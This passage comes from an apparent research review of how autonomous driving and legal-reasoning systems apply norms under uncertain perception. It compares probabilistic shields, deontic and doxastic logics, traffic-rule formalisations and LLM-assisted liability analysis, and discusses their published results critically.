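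Better information about the miners' location does not change the best choice until the probability that they are in one shaft exceeds 0.9. If the probability that they are in A is 0.8, blocking A saves eight of them on average, while blocking neither shaft saves nine. A system that rounded at 0.5 and then applied the rule for shaft A would choose wrongly whenever the probability was between 0.5 and 0.9. It could also never choose to leave both shafts open, because that is not the best action in either location. Similarly, a car should stop if there is a pedestrian and drive on if there isn't, so slowing down makes sense only when perception is uncertain.

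Those who hold that duties depend on all the facts can reply, as the philosopher G. E. Moore did, that people may act on what is probably their duty. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that the rescuers know for certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best action given all the facts. Their second example is a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best action given the facts, but nobody should do it. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, even though the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes could be the same, because the bad outcome would be much less serious.

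Kolodny and MacFarlane also reject the view that duties depend only on what the agent knows. An adviser who knows where the miners are and says "No, you ought to block A" seems to disagree with the rescuers, even though they drew the right conclusion from their own evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution is to deny that modus ponens, the step from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", is generally valid for such conditionals, while keeping most of its ordinary uses. This would be awkward for rule engines, which work largely by applying that step. Willer argues in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that the puzzle can be solved without giving up modus ponens, and the debate has continued, for instance in Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026).

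Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, defends the view that what the rescuers ought to do depends on their evidence, at least in this case. Rescuers who blocked A and happened to save everyone would still deserve blame for the risk they took. On his reading, "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" means only that blocking A would then be the best thing to happen.

A designer doesn't have to settle the logical dispute, because both sides agree that the rescuers should block neither shaft. Schwarz suggests that one way to get this result is to rank actions by their expected value given the available information. Suppose hitting a cyclist is a hundred times as bad as delaying the emergency vehicle. The car should then move right only if the probability of a cyclist is below 1%. The right threshold depends on how bad each outcome is, so whoever sets it is deciding part of what the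 norm requires.

### Making unsafe actions less likely

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) uses a version of this driving case that is useful for comparing the technical proposals. An emergency vehicle is certainly approaching, so the car should move right, but it must not do so if a cyclist is there. Suppose the network gives a 0.4 probability that a cyclist is there. With a threshold of 0.5, the system treats the cyclist as absent, and the car moves right.

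Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replace the usual shield, which blocks actions, with one that changes how often the agent chooses them. If π(a) is the probability that the learned policy chooses action a, the shielded probability is

π⁺(a) = π(a) · P(safe | a) / P(safe)

where P(safe) is the average safety of all the actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses them. The program that computes P(safe | a) is in ProbLog, the language underlying DeepProbLog. In an example by Yang and colleagues, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

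Suppose the car's policy moves right with probability 0.9 and stays in its lane with probability 0.1. Moving right is safe with probability 0.6, and staying is always safe. The overall probability of a safe action, P(safe), is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64, so the shield lowers the probability of moving right only from 0.9 to 0.54 / 0.64 ≈ 0.84. The reduction is small because the shield rules out an action completely only if the action is certain to be unsafe. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss during training, −ln P(safe), which pushes the policy itself towards safer choices.

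Yang and colleagues tested the new shield in two simple grid games and a car-racing game, with sensors that were more than 99% accurate. It led to 24.5% fewer violations than a conventional shield that received the same readings rounded to 0 or 1, which they present as evidence that rounding harms safety. But the advantage was 25.7% with perfect sensors, where rounding changes nothing, so most of the benefit must have another source. A plausible one is that the agent learns through the new shield, whereas a conventional shield gives the agent no information about which actions were rejected.

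The basic shield looks only one step ahead. Extending it to four steps in the Pac-Man-like game increased the number of sensors from 4 to 40 and the evaluation time from 0.01 to 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by learning from experience how safe a whole manoeuvre is, such as driving to the next intersection. The method multiplies the safety probabilities of the manoeuvre's steps and averages over the ways it can unfold. In a simulated town where the car sometimes repeated its last move instead of the one it had chosen, the method reduced violations by 75% compared with the one-step shield, and by 98% if the safety estimates were trained beforehand.

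Ascari and colleagues assumed noise-free sensors, so their result is about foresight, not uncertain perception. When perception is uncertain, multiplying the steps' safety probabilities could mislead. If the car spends three steps beside the same possible cyclist, and each step is safe with probability 0.6, the product is 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. But the manoeuvre is safe with probability 0.6, because the cyclist is either there throughout or not at all.

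### Norms about beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni write the agent's beliefs into the norm, using a doxastic logic (a logic of belief). With c for "there is a cyclist on the right", the logic distinguishes Bc, "the car believes that c", from B̂c, "the car cannot rule out c". If the car's confidence in c is 0.4, a ban on moving right that is conditional on Bc does not apply, but one conditional on B̂c does.

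Each norm has a weight, and the car picks the decision with the lowest total weight of violations in the worst case that its beliefs allow. Suppose the duty to move right has weight 1, the ban on moving into a cyclist has weight 2, and the car can't rule out a cyclist on its right. Staying violates the first norm, with weight 1, while moving right could violate the second, with weight 2, so the car stays. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm, so the car's decision was the best one given its beliefs but not given the facts.

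The two coincide if every norm depends only on what the agent believes and all those beliefs are true. The designer can meet the first requirement by rewording the norms in terms of beliefs. For example, the agent must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. A weighted MaxSAT solver, an existing kind of optimiser, can then find the best decision. Uncertain perception cannot guarantee the second requirement, that the beliefs are true.

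Beliefs in this logic are all or nothing, so a threshold is still needed to decide when the car may rule something out. Read literally, "cannot rule out" covers a probability of 0.001 as well as 0.4, so the car would hardly ever make way. Any cut-off that lets the car rule out small probabilities runs into Makinson's difficulty, because an agent that believes two things in this logic also believes their conjunction. Reasoning from the worst case also ignores how likely that case is. In the miners example, it correctly recommends blocking neither shaft, but it would recommend the same if the rescuers were 99.9% sure that the miners were in shaft A. Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement and test the method.

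### Degrees of compliance and degrees of ignorance

*Mechanical Conscience* makes compliance itself a matter of degree. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, give each norm a function φ that is negative when an action violates the norm, by an amount that measures how badly. If the norm requires 1.5 metres of clearance from a cyclist, passing at 1 metre gives φ = −0.5. A filter then looks for the action u that minimises

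(u − planned action)² + η · (weighted violations + ρ · Ω)

where η sets the strength of correction, ρ the aversion to uncertainty, and Ω is 1 minus the probability of the likelier verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

If the car plans to pass a clearly visible cyclist at 1 metre and η is 0.4, with distances in metres and a norm weight of 1, the filter settles on 1.2 metres. It restores the full 1.5 metres only when η is at least 1. The strict norm has become a penalty that the system may accept. For the possible cyclist, suppose the filter's best estimate is that nobody is there, so it counts no violation. Then only the uncertainty term, with Ω = 0.4, counts against moving right. If the planned move is 1 metre, staying in the lane carries a penalty of 1, so the car stays only if η × ρ is greater than 2.5. The uncertainty term is also oddly symmetric, since Ω is 0.4 whether the action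 is probably acceptable or probably unacceptable.

In a small simulation with four moving agents, the filter reduced the share of time steps with near-collisions from 18.7% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Nearly all the reduction came from adding a norm about the distance between agents. The comparison varied the norms but not the uncertainty term, and Batzorig and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative.

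A single probability also doesn't indicate how much evidence lies behind it. The network might output 0.4 after a clear view of an ambiguous shape, or because glare from the sun has hidden the scene from the camera. Subjective logic distinguishes the two cases by representing belief, disbelief and uncertainty as three numbers that add up to 1. The clear view might give (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the glare (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

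Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, combine this notation with deontic logic and a learning method that tries to make the world more predictable for everyone involved. Their example is an agent that distributes water during a drought. They suggest that a community's ethical priority may fall in proportion to the uncertainty of the data about it. On the road, this rule would mean that a blinded camera weakens the cyclist's claim to protection when caution matters most. A designer could as easily use the third number to strengthen the claim as uncertainty rises. Lerma and Peñaloza also exclude actions that are sufficiently likely to violate a norm, which again requires a threshold. They report no measured results.

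| Approach | What the car does at "cyclist, 0.4" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding at 0.5 | Moves right | Served as the comparison in the shield tests |
| Probabilistic logic shield | Moves right 84% of the time instead of 90% | Simple games, including noisy sensors |
| Doxastic deontic logic | Stays in its lane | None yet |
| Graded compliance | Depends on η and ρ | Small simulation that did not vary uncertainty |
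| Subjective logic in NAEL | Depends on how uncertainty affects priority | None yet |

### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

A network is calibrated if, for example, a cyclist is present in 40% of the cases where it reports 0.4. Suppose an overconfident network reports 0.05 in those cases instead. Rounding at 0.5 is already wrong at 0.4 because it treats the cyclist as absent, though giving the same answer at 0.05 can make it look robust. A threshold of 0.1, chosen because the stakes are high, would keep the car in its lane at 0.4 but let it move at 0.05.

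The shield becomes almost useless, because it computes that moving right is safe with probability 0.95 and lowers the chance of that choice only from 0.9 to 0.895. Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original, but they measure safety by the shield's own probabilities. If those probabilities rank the actions wrongly, the shield can make the car more dangerous.

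In the doxastic logic, a wrong probability can reverse what the norm requires. If the designer treats anything below 0.1 as ruled out, the car now falsely believes there is no cyclist, and the reworded norm obliges it to move right. Conversely, if an underconfident network never outputs a probability below 0.1, the car never makes way for an ambulance.

With graded compliance, Ω drops from 0.4 to 0.05, so η × ρ would have to exceed 20 instead of 2.5 to keep the car in its lane. Subjective logic is meant to handle ignorance, but a network that fails to detect its own ignorance would output something like (0.05, 0.95, 0). The third number, which represents uncertainty, needs its own calibration, and an ordinary classifier does not produce it.

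Calibration on average may not be enough, because a reported 0.4 could correspond to a true frequency of 0.2 by day and 0.6 at night. Strict norms also depend on small probabilities, which are hard to check because 100 scenes would contain about one cyclist if the chance were 1% and about three if it were 3%. Reasoning shortcuts can also produce confident errors, and BEARS only partly corrected this overconfidence on real driving images. Finally, a detector can be well calibrated without being useful. If 2% of scenes contain a cyclist, a network that outputs 0.02 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its output can't be used to decide when the car should stay in its lane.

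## How well do the combinations work in driving?

Traffic law is a convenient test case because legislators have spelled it out in detail, simulators make experiments cheap, and breaches are often easy to recognise. But as the BDD-OIA experiment showed, good driving does not prove that a system perceived the road correctly. It therefore matters whether the researchers in each driving study checked the system's concepts against the ground truth or only checked what the car did.

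### From a statute to a formula

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers to keep a distance generally large enough for them to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, distinguish two steps in making such a rule checkable. Codification gives the rule a logical structure, and concretisation gives each term a measurable meaning.

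For codification, researchers mostly use temporal logic, in which G means "at every moment". Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, write the distance rule as

G(precedes(other, car) → keeps_safe_distance(car, other))

The second predicate is true when the gap between the two vehicles is larger than

d = v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + vt

where v is the car's speed, b is how hard it can brake, and t is its reaction time, while w and c are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. The three terms are the car's braking distance, the distance the other vehicle covers while braking, and the distance the car travels before it reacts.

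Lin and colleagues set the reaction time t at 0.4 seconds and the following vehicle's braking b at 6 m/s². If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² and both are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the safe distance is 33.3 − 20 + 8 = 21.3 metres. With a reaction time of one second, closer to a human driver's, it is 33.3 metres. A German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 36 metres. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that researchers who formalised this provision worked with legal experts and drew on court decisions and standard formulas like this one, because the statute contains no number.

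The formula also needs facts that a radar cannot measure directly. If a wet road halves how hard both vehicles can brake, the safe distance in the example rises from 21.3 to 34.7 metres. A car that misclassifies the wet road as dry will use the shorter distance, even if it measures the gap and both speeds perfectly.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions, such as convoys and queues that are just moving off. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles these exceptions with two versions of the rule. The first confirms compliance only when it is certain, and the second reports a violation only when that is certain, for example when neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. Cases in between get no verdict, which seems right for a word that the legislator left open.

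Esterle and colleagues put exceptions into the "if" part of the formula. A rule with a time limit, such as three seconds for a driver to restore the gap after another car cuts in, requires metric temporal logic, a richer language that attaches durations to the operators. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into this logic, which is called autoformalisation.

These temporal formulas contain no operator for obligation. A checker reports a violation when a drive makes the formula false, but it needs something more to handle conflicting rules. Lin and colleagues found such a conflict when testing SanDRA, in which a language model proposes manoeuvres and a checker computes the positions the car could reach while obeying the formulas. The checker rejects a manoeuvre if there are no such positions.

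At a simulated German junction, Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to "drive faster". It first proposed accelerating into the right-hand lane, which the checker found would lead to a collision. Its third choice, slowing down in the same lane, was safe but illegal. The car was going too fast to keep its distance unless it braked abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The system fell back on an emergency stop. This removed the conflict because Lin and colleagues had chosen a constitutive rule under which carrying out a fail-safe manoeuvre counts as a reason to brake abruptly.

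Lin and colleagues tested the model on 800 recorded urban scenes, and at least one of its three best proposals was safe in 99.8% of cases on average. The test left out the traffic rules because many of the recorded drivers had broken them. The positions of other vehicles came from the recordings, so the result assumes that the model has correct information about them. Lin and colleagues also tried putting the traffic rules in the prompt, but the model's first proposal was safe only slightly more often.

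### Blame as a measurable quantity

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. They observed that no car can guarantee absolute safety, since a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if a neighbour swerves into it. They therefore designed their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), to ensure that a car never causes an accident, although it may still be involved in one. They also wanted a standard that engineers could verify and that would not make cars so cautious that they blocked traffic.

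*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) summarises the model in four parts:

1. A formula gives the safe distance from the speeds, the response time and the assumed acceleration and braking.
2. A car that is closer than this is in a dangerous situation.
3. It must then carry out a prescribed "proper response".
4. If there is a collision, the party that failed to respond properly is responsible.

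*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, and the safe distance is 21.3 metres, the rear car has to respond within its reaction time. If it does not, and the front car brakes and they collide, the rear car is to blame. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses this safe distance, which comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as a predicate in temporal logic to define dangerous situations for testing.

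*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a sympathetic introduction, describes two important limits. The proof of safety assumes that other vehicles follow the same principles, and human drivers may not. Each rule and its proof also apply to only one kind of situation, such as cutting in or crossing, so engineers have to write and prove a new rule for every new kind.

Another objection is that who is at fault can depend on the choice of parameters. If the gap is 25 metres, the rear car is at a safe distance under the dry-road figures above but in a dangerous situation under the wet-road ones. Whoever sets the assumed braking rates therefore partly determines blame in advance. Perception errors can also hide a breach. If the rear car's sensors overestimate the gap, its log may record a safe distance when the car was too close.

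### Where the rules enter the vehicle

Manas and colleagues sort this research by the part of the vehicle that uses the rules. In planning, a rule can exclude a manoeuvre, penalise it, or serve as a final check before the car acts. Some planners rank the rules in a "rulebook", so the car may cross a lane marking to avoid a collision but may not cause a collision to avoid crossing a lane marking.

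The car can use norms to predict what others will do. For example, it can usually assume that nobody will make a U-turn where a sign forbids it. Some drivers do break the rules, and Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a network to recognise when a driver is about to do so, using the degree to which each driver currently satisfies the rule's formula. Treating a norm as a description of behaviour is reasonable in forecasting, provided that the car also expects violations, but it is a mistake when training a concept extractor, as in the earlier example of the driver who illegally passed a pedestrian.

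In perception, the written rules are mostly facts about the world. For instance, one system uses the rest of the scene to infer objects that the sensors may have missed. On real driving data, its first guess was right 87% of the time. This tests the system's concepts directly, but because the system relies on what is usual in a scene, it may be least useful when something unusual is on the road.

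### ROAD-R: do the labels make sense together?

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested written rules for perception on 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and used a set of 41 labels to record what each one was, what it was doing and where it was. The researchers added 243 rules. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Only five million of the roughly two trillion possible label combinations satisfy every rule.

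The requirements are not norms. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere, and because expressing the rule would have required something like a deontic operator.

Six detectors that were state of the art at the time broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions at every confidence threshold plotted, and in 99% at the strictest. All six sometimes reported a light as both red and green. But the overall figure probably sounds worse than it is, because many of the violations at strict thresholds were probably missing labels, not contradictory ones. Two of the requirements are that every box must contain an agent and that every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A prediction with no labels at all breaks exactly these two, and the typical prediction broke about two requirements.

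Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds a penalty to the training loss, using fuzzy logic. The other corrects the finished prediction with a MaxSAT solver, which takes about a millisecond. These are the results for the detector that performed best with both remedies combined:

| Version | Accuracy (out of 100) | Requirements guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 30.78 | No |
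| Penalty in training | 31.78 | No |
| Correction of the output | 30.78 | Yes |
| Both | 31.81 | Yes |

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from the penalty, but it did not significantly reduce violations for any detector. Only the correction guaranteed that there were no violations. All six detectors became less accurate when the solver made its corrections by changing as few labels as possible. Protecting the labels that a detector usually gets right avoided this loss.

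ROAD-R measured the concepts directly and did not test driving decisions. Its results show that consistent labels can still be inaccurate, since the corrected labels satisfied every requirement but had an accuracy score of only 31.81. For example, if a detector mistakes a crossing pedestrian for a crossing cyclist, the labels are still consistent with each other. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) uses the dataset to argue for building requirements into machine learning from the start, because otherwise the vehicle's control system has to handle every impossible prediction.

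Later work has mostly reduced the method's computing needs or accounted for uncertainty in its predictions. Manas and colleagues report that *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) reduced the memory needed for the penalty from over 100 gigabytes to under 25. The penalty helped most when labels were scarce, raising precision by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the data was labelled. Another method outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and uses background knowledge to remove combinations that make no sense. This made the sets up to 80% smaller without losing the guarantee.

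### Training a driving model on the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, applied actual norms, taken from the UK Highway Code. Their driving model receives an image, the car's speed and other data, and a navigation instruction, and it outputs throttle and steering. Training worked as follows:

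1. The model learned to imitate an automated driver on about 20,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator.
2. For each image, it then generated four candidate actions, and a simple motion model projected where each would lead.
3. A separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, turned the image into a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road was wet. This model was frozen, meaning that training did not change it.
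4. A rule engine used these facts to find which rules applied, and scored each action +1 for a rule it satisfied and −1 for a rule it violated.
5. Training favoured actions that scored well and stayed close to what the automated driver had done.

The engine had three rules. The car must not exceed the lowest of four speed thresholds, which depend on the road layout, other road users, weather and visibility. It must keep a following distance that grows in bad conditions. And it must start to slow down when certain pedestrians or cyclists have priority. The researchers based the thresholds on their own interpretation of the Code.

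The baseline was the same model after step 1. Dagda and colleagues compared it with three reinforcement learning algorithms on about 3,600 held-out images. The best algorithm, Dr. GRPO, gave these results:

| Measure | Imitation only | After training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Speed score (−1 to +1) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Distance score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority score | −1.00 | 1.00 |

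The imitation model never slowed down when someone else had priority, yet it still passed 92.9% of the time overall, so such cases made up at most about 7% of the total. A regulator who saw only the overall rate would have missed the model's most dangerous fault.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the rules. The second stage of training also reduced the average throttle error from 47% to 19%, and Dagda and colleagues did not test a model that had the same extra training without any rules. They did try removing one rule at a time. Removing the priority rule raised violations of it from 0% to 6.1%, but those violations also rose to 5.4% when the speed rule was removed instead, and to 4.4% when the distance rule was. This doesn't fit well with the study's conclusion that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes.

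Because the concept extractor is frozen, training with the rules cannot introduce reasoning shortcuts into it, and it needs no new concept labels. It can still make ordinary mistakes, as a separately trained object detector can. The prompt includes the constraints that a road can have only one kind of surface and that a pedestrian is present whenever one is crossing. As in ROAD-R, these constraints make the facts consistent, but the facts can still be wrong.

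Dagda and colleagues do not report checking whether the extracted facts were correct, although this would have been easy because CARLA records the true state of the scene. The same extractor supplied the facts for both training and the final evaluation. If it missed a pedestrian, the priority rule did not apply, and the evaluation counted no violation.

One result suggests that the pass rate may hide the extractor's errors. The largest improvement under the speed rule was on icy roads, where the pass rate rose from 43.6% to 100%. Yet the study describes its data as coming from clear and rainy weather. If that description is complete, the extractor mistook wet roads for icy ones, and the model learned to slow down on them. That error would be fairly harmless, but the pass rate would be just as high if the extractor had made the more dangerous error of mistaking icy roads for wet ones.

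The model was also tested only on predicting actions for recorded scenes, and the study leaves driving in the simulator to later work.

### Finding the law that applies

A full traffic code contains hundreds of provisions, and a driving system must first identify which ones apply. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and built a tree of 227 scenario tags, such as "T-intersection". A language model labels each provision with the tags it mentions, using a short learned prompt for each tag. The system then retrieves every provision whose tags are all present in the current scene, and the language model turns these provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do.

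The baselines were plain prompting, fine-tuning, and two kinds of retrieval, which look up relevant text before the model answers.

| Task | Best baseline | New method | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to tags | 0.513 (ordinary retrieval) | 0.804 | 29.1 |
| Deriving mandatory behaviour | 0.364 (ordinary retrieval) | 0.733 | 36.9 |
| Deriving prohibited behaviour | 0.390 (graph-based retrieval) | 0.772 | 38.2 |

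All the methods used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, so the comparison does not show how a stronger one would do with plain prompting. The matching test covered the 310 provisions. For the other two tasks, Jian and colleagues used a dataset of 5,897 traffic scenarios, reduced to 896 distinct combinations of tags. The scores for these tasks measure how many words the output shares with a reference answer, so "yield to trams" scores 0.67 when the right answer is "yield to pedestrians".

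The matching test measures concepts only on the legal side, by checking whether the words of a provision lead to the right tags. The other driving studies set this link by hand. The tags for each scene came from the dataset rather than a camera, so the test leaves out perception errors. One missing tag is enough to lose a provision. If the perception system misses a work zone, the car never retrieves the duties that apply there. Extra tags can only add provisions, so an exception for emergency vehicles would appear next to the general rule without cancelling it, and a later step would have to resolve the conflict.

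Jian and colleagues also built a monitor that checks a car's behaviour against these requirements as it drives. They used it at a national competition, where 20 automated driving systems went through 15 scenarios on real roads with virtual traffic. The monitor found that 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, and that more than half failed to yield when required, for instance to emergency vehicles or pedestrians at marked crossings. Experts confirmed these findings. The monitor received the paths of the car and the virtual traffic as data, so the results support its rules but do not test its perception.

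The researchers suspect that many of the systems represent other road users only as physical objects, without representing who has priority. If so, the systems' vocabulary was too coarse to express the norm. For example, a system can detect every ambulance and still have no category for vehicles it must let pass.

### What happens when facts are missing

In *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving*, Saz, Xu and Fekri (2026) deliberately kept perception errors out of their experiment. In CARLA, several cars each see part of a scene and send a limited number of facts, usually 25, to a roadside computer. The computer applies 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook and sends back warnings and right-of-way decisions. A language model in each car then chooses what the car does.

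The researchers compared two ways of choosing which facts and conclusions to send. In ten scenarios, there were no collisions when they selected by relevance to the rules, but at least one in every scenario when they selected at random. The results table lists 22 collisions for random selection, although the introduction gives 16. Random selection is an easy baseline to beat, and it passed on only 45% of the relevant facts from the cars, compared with 93% for selection by relevance.

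Saz and colleagues traced every collision to a missing fact or an undelivered warning, and found that the cars had acted sensibly on the information they received. In one scenario, the roadside computer never had both the distance between two cars and their closing speed in time to derive the warning. The rules were the same in the runs with and without collisions. A perception system that missed the same facts would have left the cars just as poorly informed.

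## How well do they work on legal cases and liability?

In systems that handle legal cases, a language model reads the case file and reports which legal criteria the case satisfies, much as the camera and its network report what is on the road in a car. A program then applies the law to those answers. Liability suits this arrangement because it follows from separate criteria such as duty, breach and causation. The model's answers are also easier to check than the network's output in most of the driving studies, because a court usually states which criteria it found satisfied. But some criteria have no settled meaning, so even a model that reads the file without error cannot simply look up whether the case satisfies them.

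### Criteria without a fixed boundary

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this property of legal language open texture. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its wording does not settle whether it covers roller skates or toy cars, so somebody has to decide when a case comes up. "Reasonable care" and "foreseeable risk" are at least as open to interpretation.

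An annotator with a better view could correctly label an image of a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but a better view of an accident would not settle whether the driver took reasonable care. A classifier trained on past judgments learns where courts have drawn the line so far, and the next court may draw it elsewhere. This limits what concept labels can achieve, because the labels are themselves legal decisions, and two lawyers can disagree about one even when both have read the file correctly.

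Lee's *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes Zarja Hude's proposal, based on Hart's theory, to have a logic engine decide the easy cases and a neural model decide the hard ones. Other designs divide the work within each case. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a study of online hate speech, uses a fixed decision tree for the overall reasoning and a language model only to assess the open-textured elements. It reports that this makes classification more reliable.

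### A Dutch insolvency rule as a program

*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) applies the same division to Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act. When a company goes bankrupt, an insolvency practitioner takes control of its assets and may cancel earlier transactions that left the creditors worse off. In the paper's example, a director sells himself the company car some months before the bankruptcy and sets the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company. He recovers his claim in full at the other creditors' expense.

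Simplified, the rule is

legal act ∧ voluntary ∧ prejudice ∧ debtor knew ∧ (counterparty knew ∨ no consideration) → avoidable

A transaction is voluntary if neither statute nor contract required it, even if the debtor had practically no alternative. "Knew" includes "ought to have known", and "no consideration" means the other party gave nothing in return. Because knowledge is hard to prove, the law presumes it for certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, unless the other side rebuts this.

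The researchers wrote the rule in Catala, a programming language for statutes that places code next to the provision it encodes. An insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar helped. While writing the program, they found gaps in the statute, such as the lack of a rule for which date falls one year before 29 February (they chose 28 February). They left the open-textured terms to be decided outside the program and entered as true or false.

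A language model fills in these inputs. One prompt extracts the plainer facts, such as the dates, and three others deal with voluntariness, prejudice and knowledge. The knowledge prompt covers eight inputs, including whether each presumption has been rebutted. For the open-textured terms, the model also receives up to *k* similar judgments from a collection of 846, along with decisions by other courts in the same litigation.

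Boven and colleagues tested three models on ten cases, which the first author annotated by hand. The F1 scores cover the criteria and the verdict together.

| Model | F1, k = 0 | F1, k = 5 | F1, k = 10 | Correct verdicts out of 10 (k = 0, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 7, 7, 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 6, 6, 6 |

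The retrieved judgments made practically no difference to the scores. Ten cases are also too few to rank the models. Even if the cases were a random sample, seven correct verdicts would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 93%. But most of the cases came from a journal that publishes legally interesting ones, so they are probably harder than average.

Retrieval gave the models precedents to cite, but in one case Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same precedent and reached opposite conclusions about whether a payment to a third party had harmed the creditors. Gemini applied the precedent by analogy, while GPT-5.5 treated the payment as merely correcting a bank's mistake. The court agreed with GPT-5.5, but the researchers consider both conclusions defensible.

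The combined score hides a large difference between the criteria. At k = 5, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on voluntariness, 0.86 on prejudice and only 0.23 on knowledge. About six out of every seven knowledge inputs that it marked as true were wrong. It still reached seven correct verdicts, which is possible because a verdict does not depend on every input. For example, if a transaction was not voluntary, nobody can cancel it under Article 42, whatever the parties knew. The program can therefore reach the same verdict as the court for reasons the court would reject, just as the car in the dashcam example can stop correctly while reporting a pedestrian as a red light.

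### A wrong verdict from a correct program

One of the ten cases concerned a transaction from 2005 and a bankruptcy order from 2009. At k = 5, all three models got it wrong in the same way:

1. Each model reported that the debtor's knowledge of the harm was unproven.
2. The program compared the dates, found them more than a year apart, and applied no presumption of knowledge.
3. With knowledge neither proven nor presumed, one condition of Article 42 failed, and the program concluded that the transaction was not avoidable.

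The court decided the opposite. It treated the debtor's knowledge as established because the other side had not sufficiently disputed it, not because it had found evidence that the models overlooked. Boven and colleagues point out that this is hard to infer from the text the models received.

In effect, the court applied a constitutive rule that whatever a party does not adequately dispute counts as established. That rule belongs to civil procedure, but the program encodes only three articles of the Bankruptcy Act. The program could have represented the court's reasoning with an extra input for whether the parties had disputed the point, though a model would still have had to judge what counts as adequate dispute.

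Mistral's second mistake in this case was to place the 2005 transaction within a year of the 2009 bankruptcy and invoke the presumption. The program rejected this because it calculates from the dates, but Mistral's written explanation stayed the same. Anyone who read the explanation to understand the verdict would have found an argument that the program had rejected.

### L4L: models that also write the formulas

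People wrote the rules in *Machina Pauliana*, but L4L, a 2025 system for criminal cases, also uses language models to translate the law into formulas. As Lee describes it, one model acts as prosecutor and another as defence, and each extracts facts about the suspects. The system then passes the facts and the translated statutes to Z3, an SMT solver, which checks whether formulas, including ones about numbers, can all be true together. If they cannot, Z3 returns an unsatisfiable core, a small group of formulas that contradict each other. A model revises the formulas based on this conflict, and the loop repeats. Finally, another model writes the verdict.

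Suppose a provision applies only to adults, the prosecutor model outputs a claim that it applies, and the suspect's age in the file is 17. The core would contain the provision, the claim and the age. The right repair is to withdraw the claim, but changing the age or rewriting the provision would also remove the contradiction. The solver detects the conflict but does not identify which formula is wrong.

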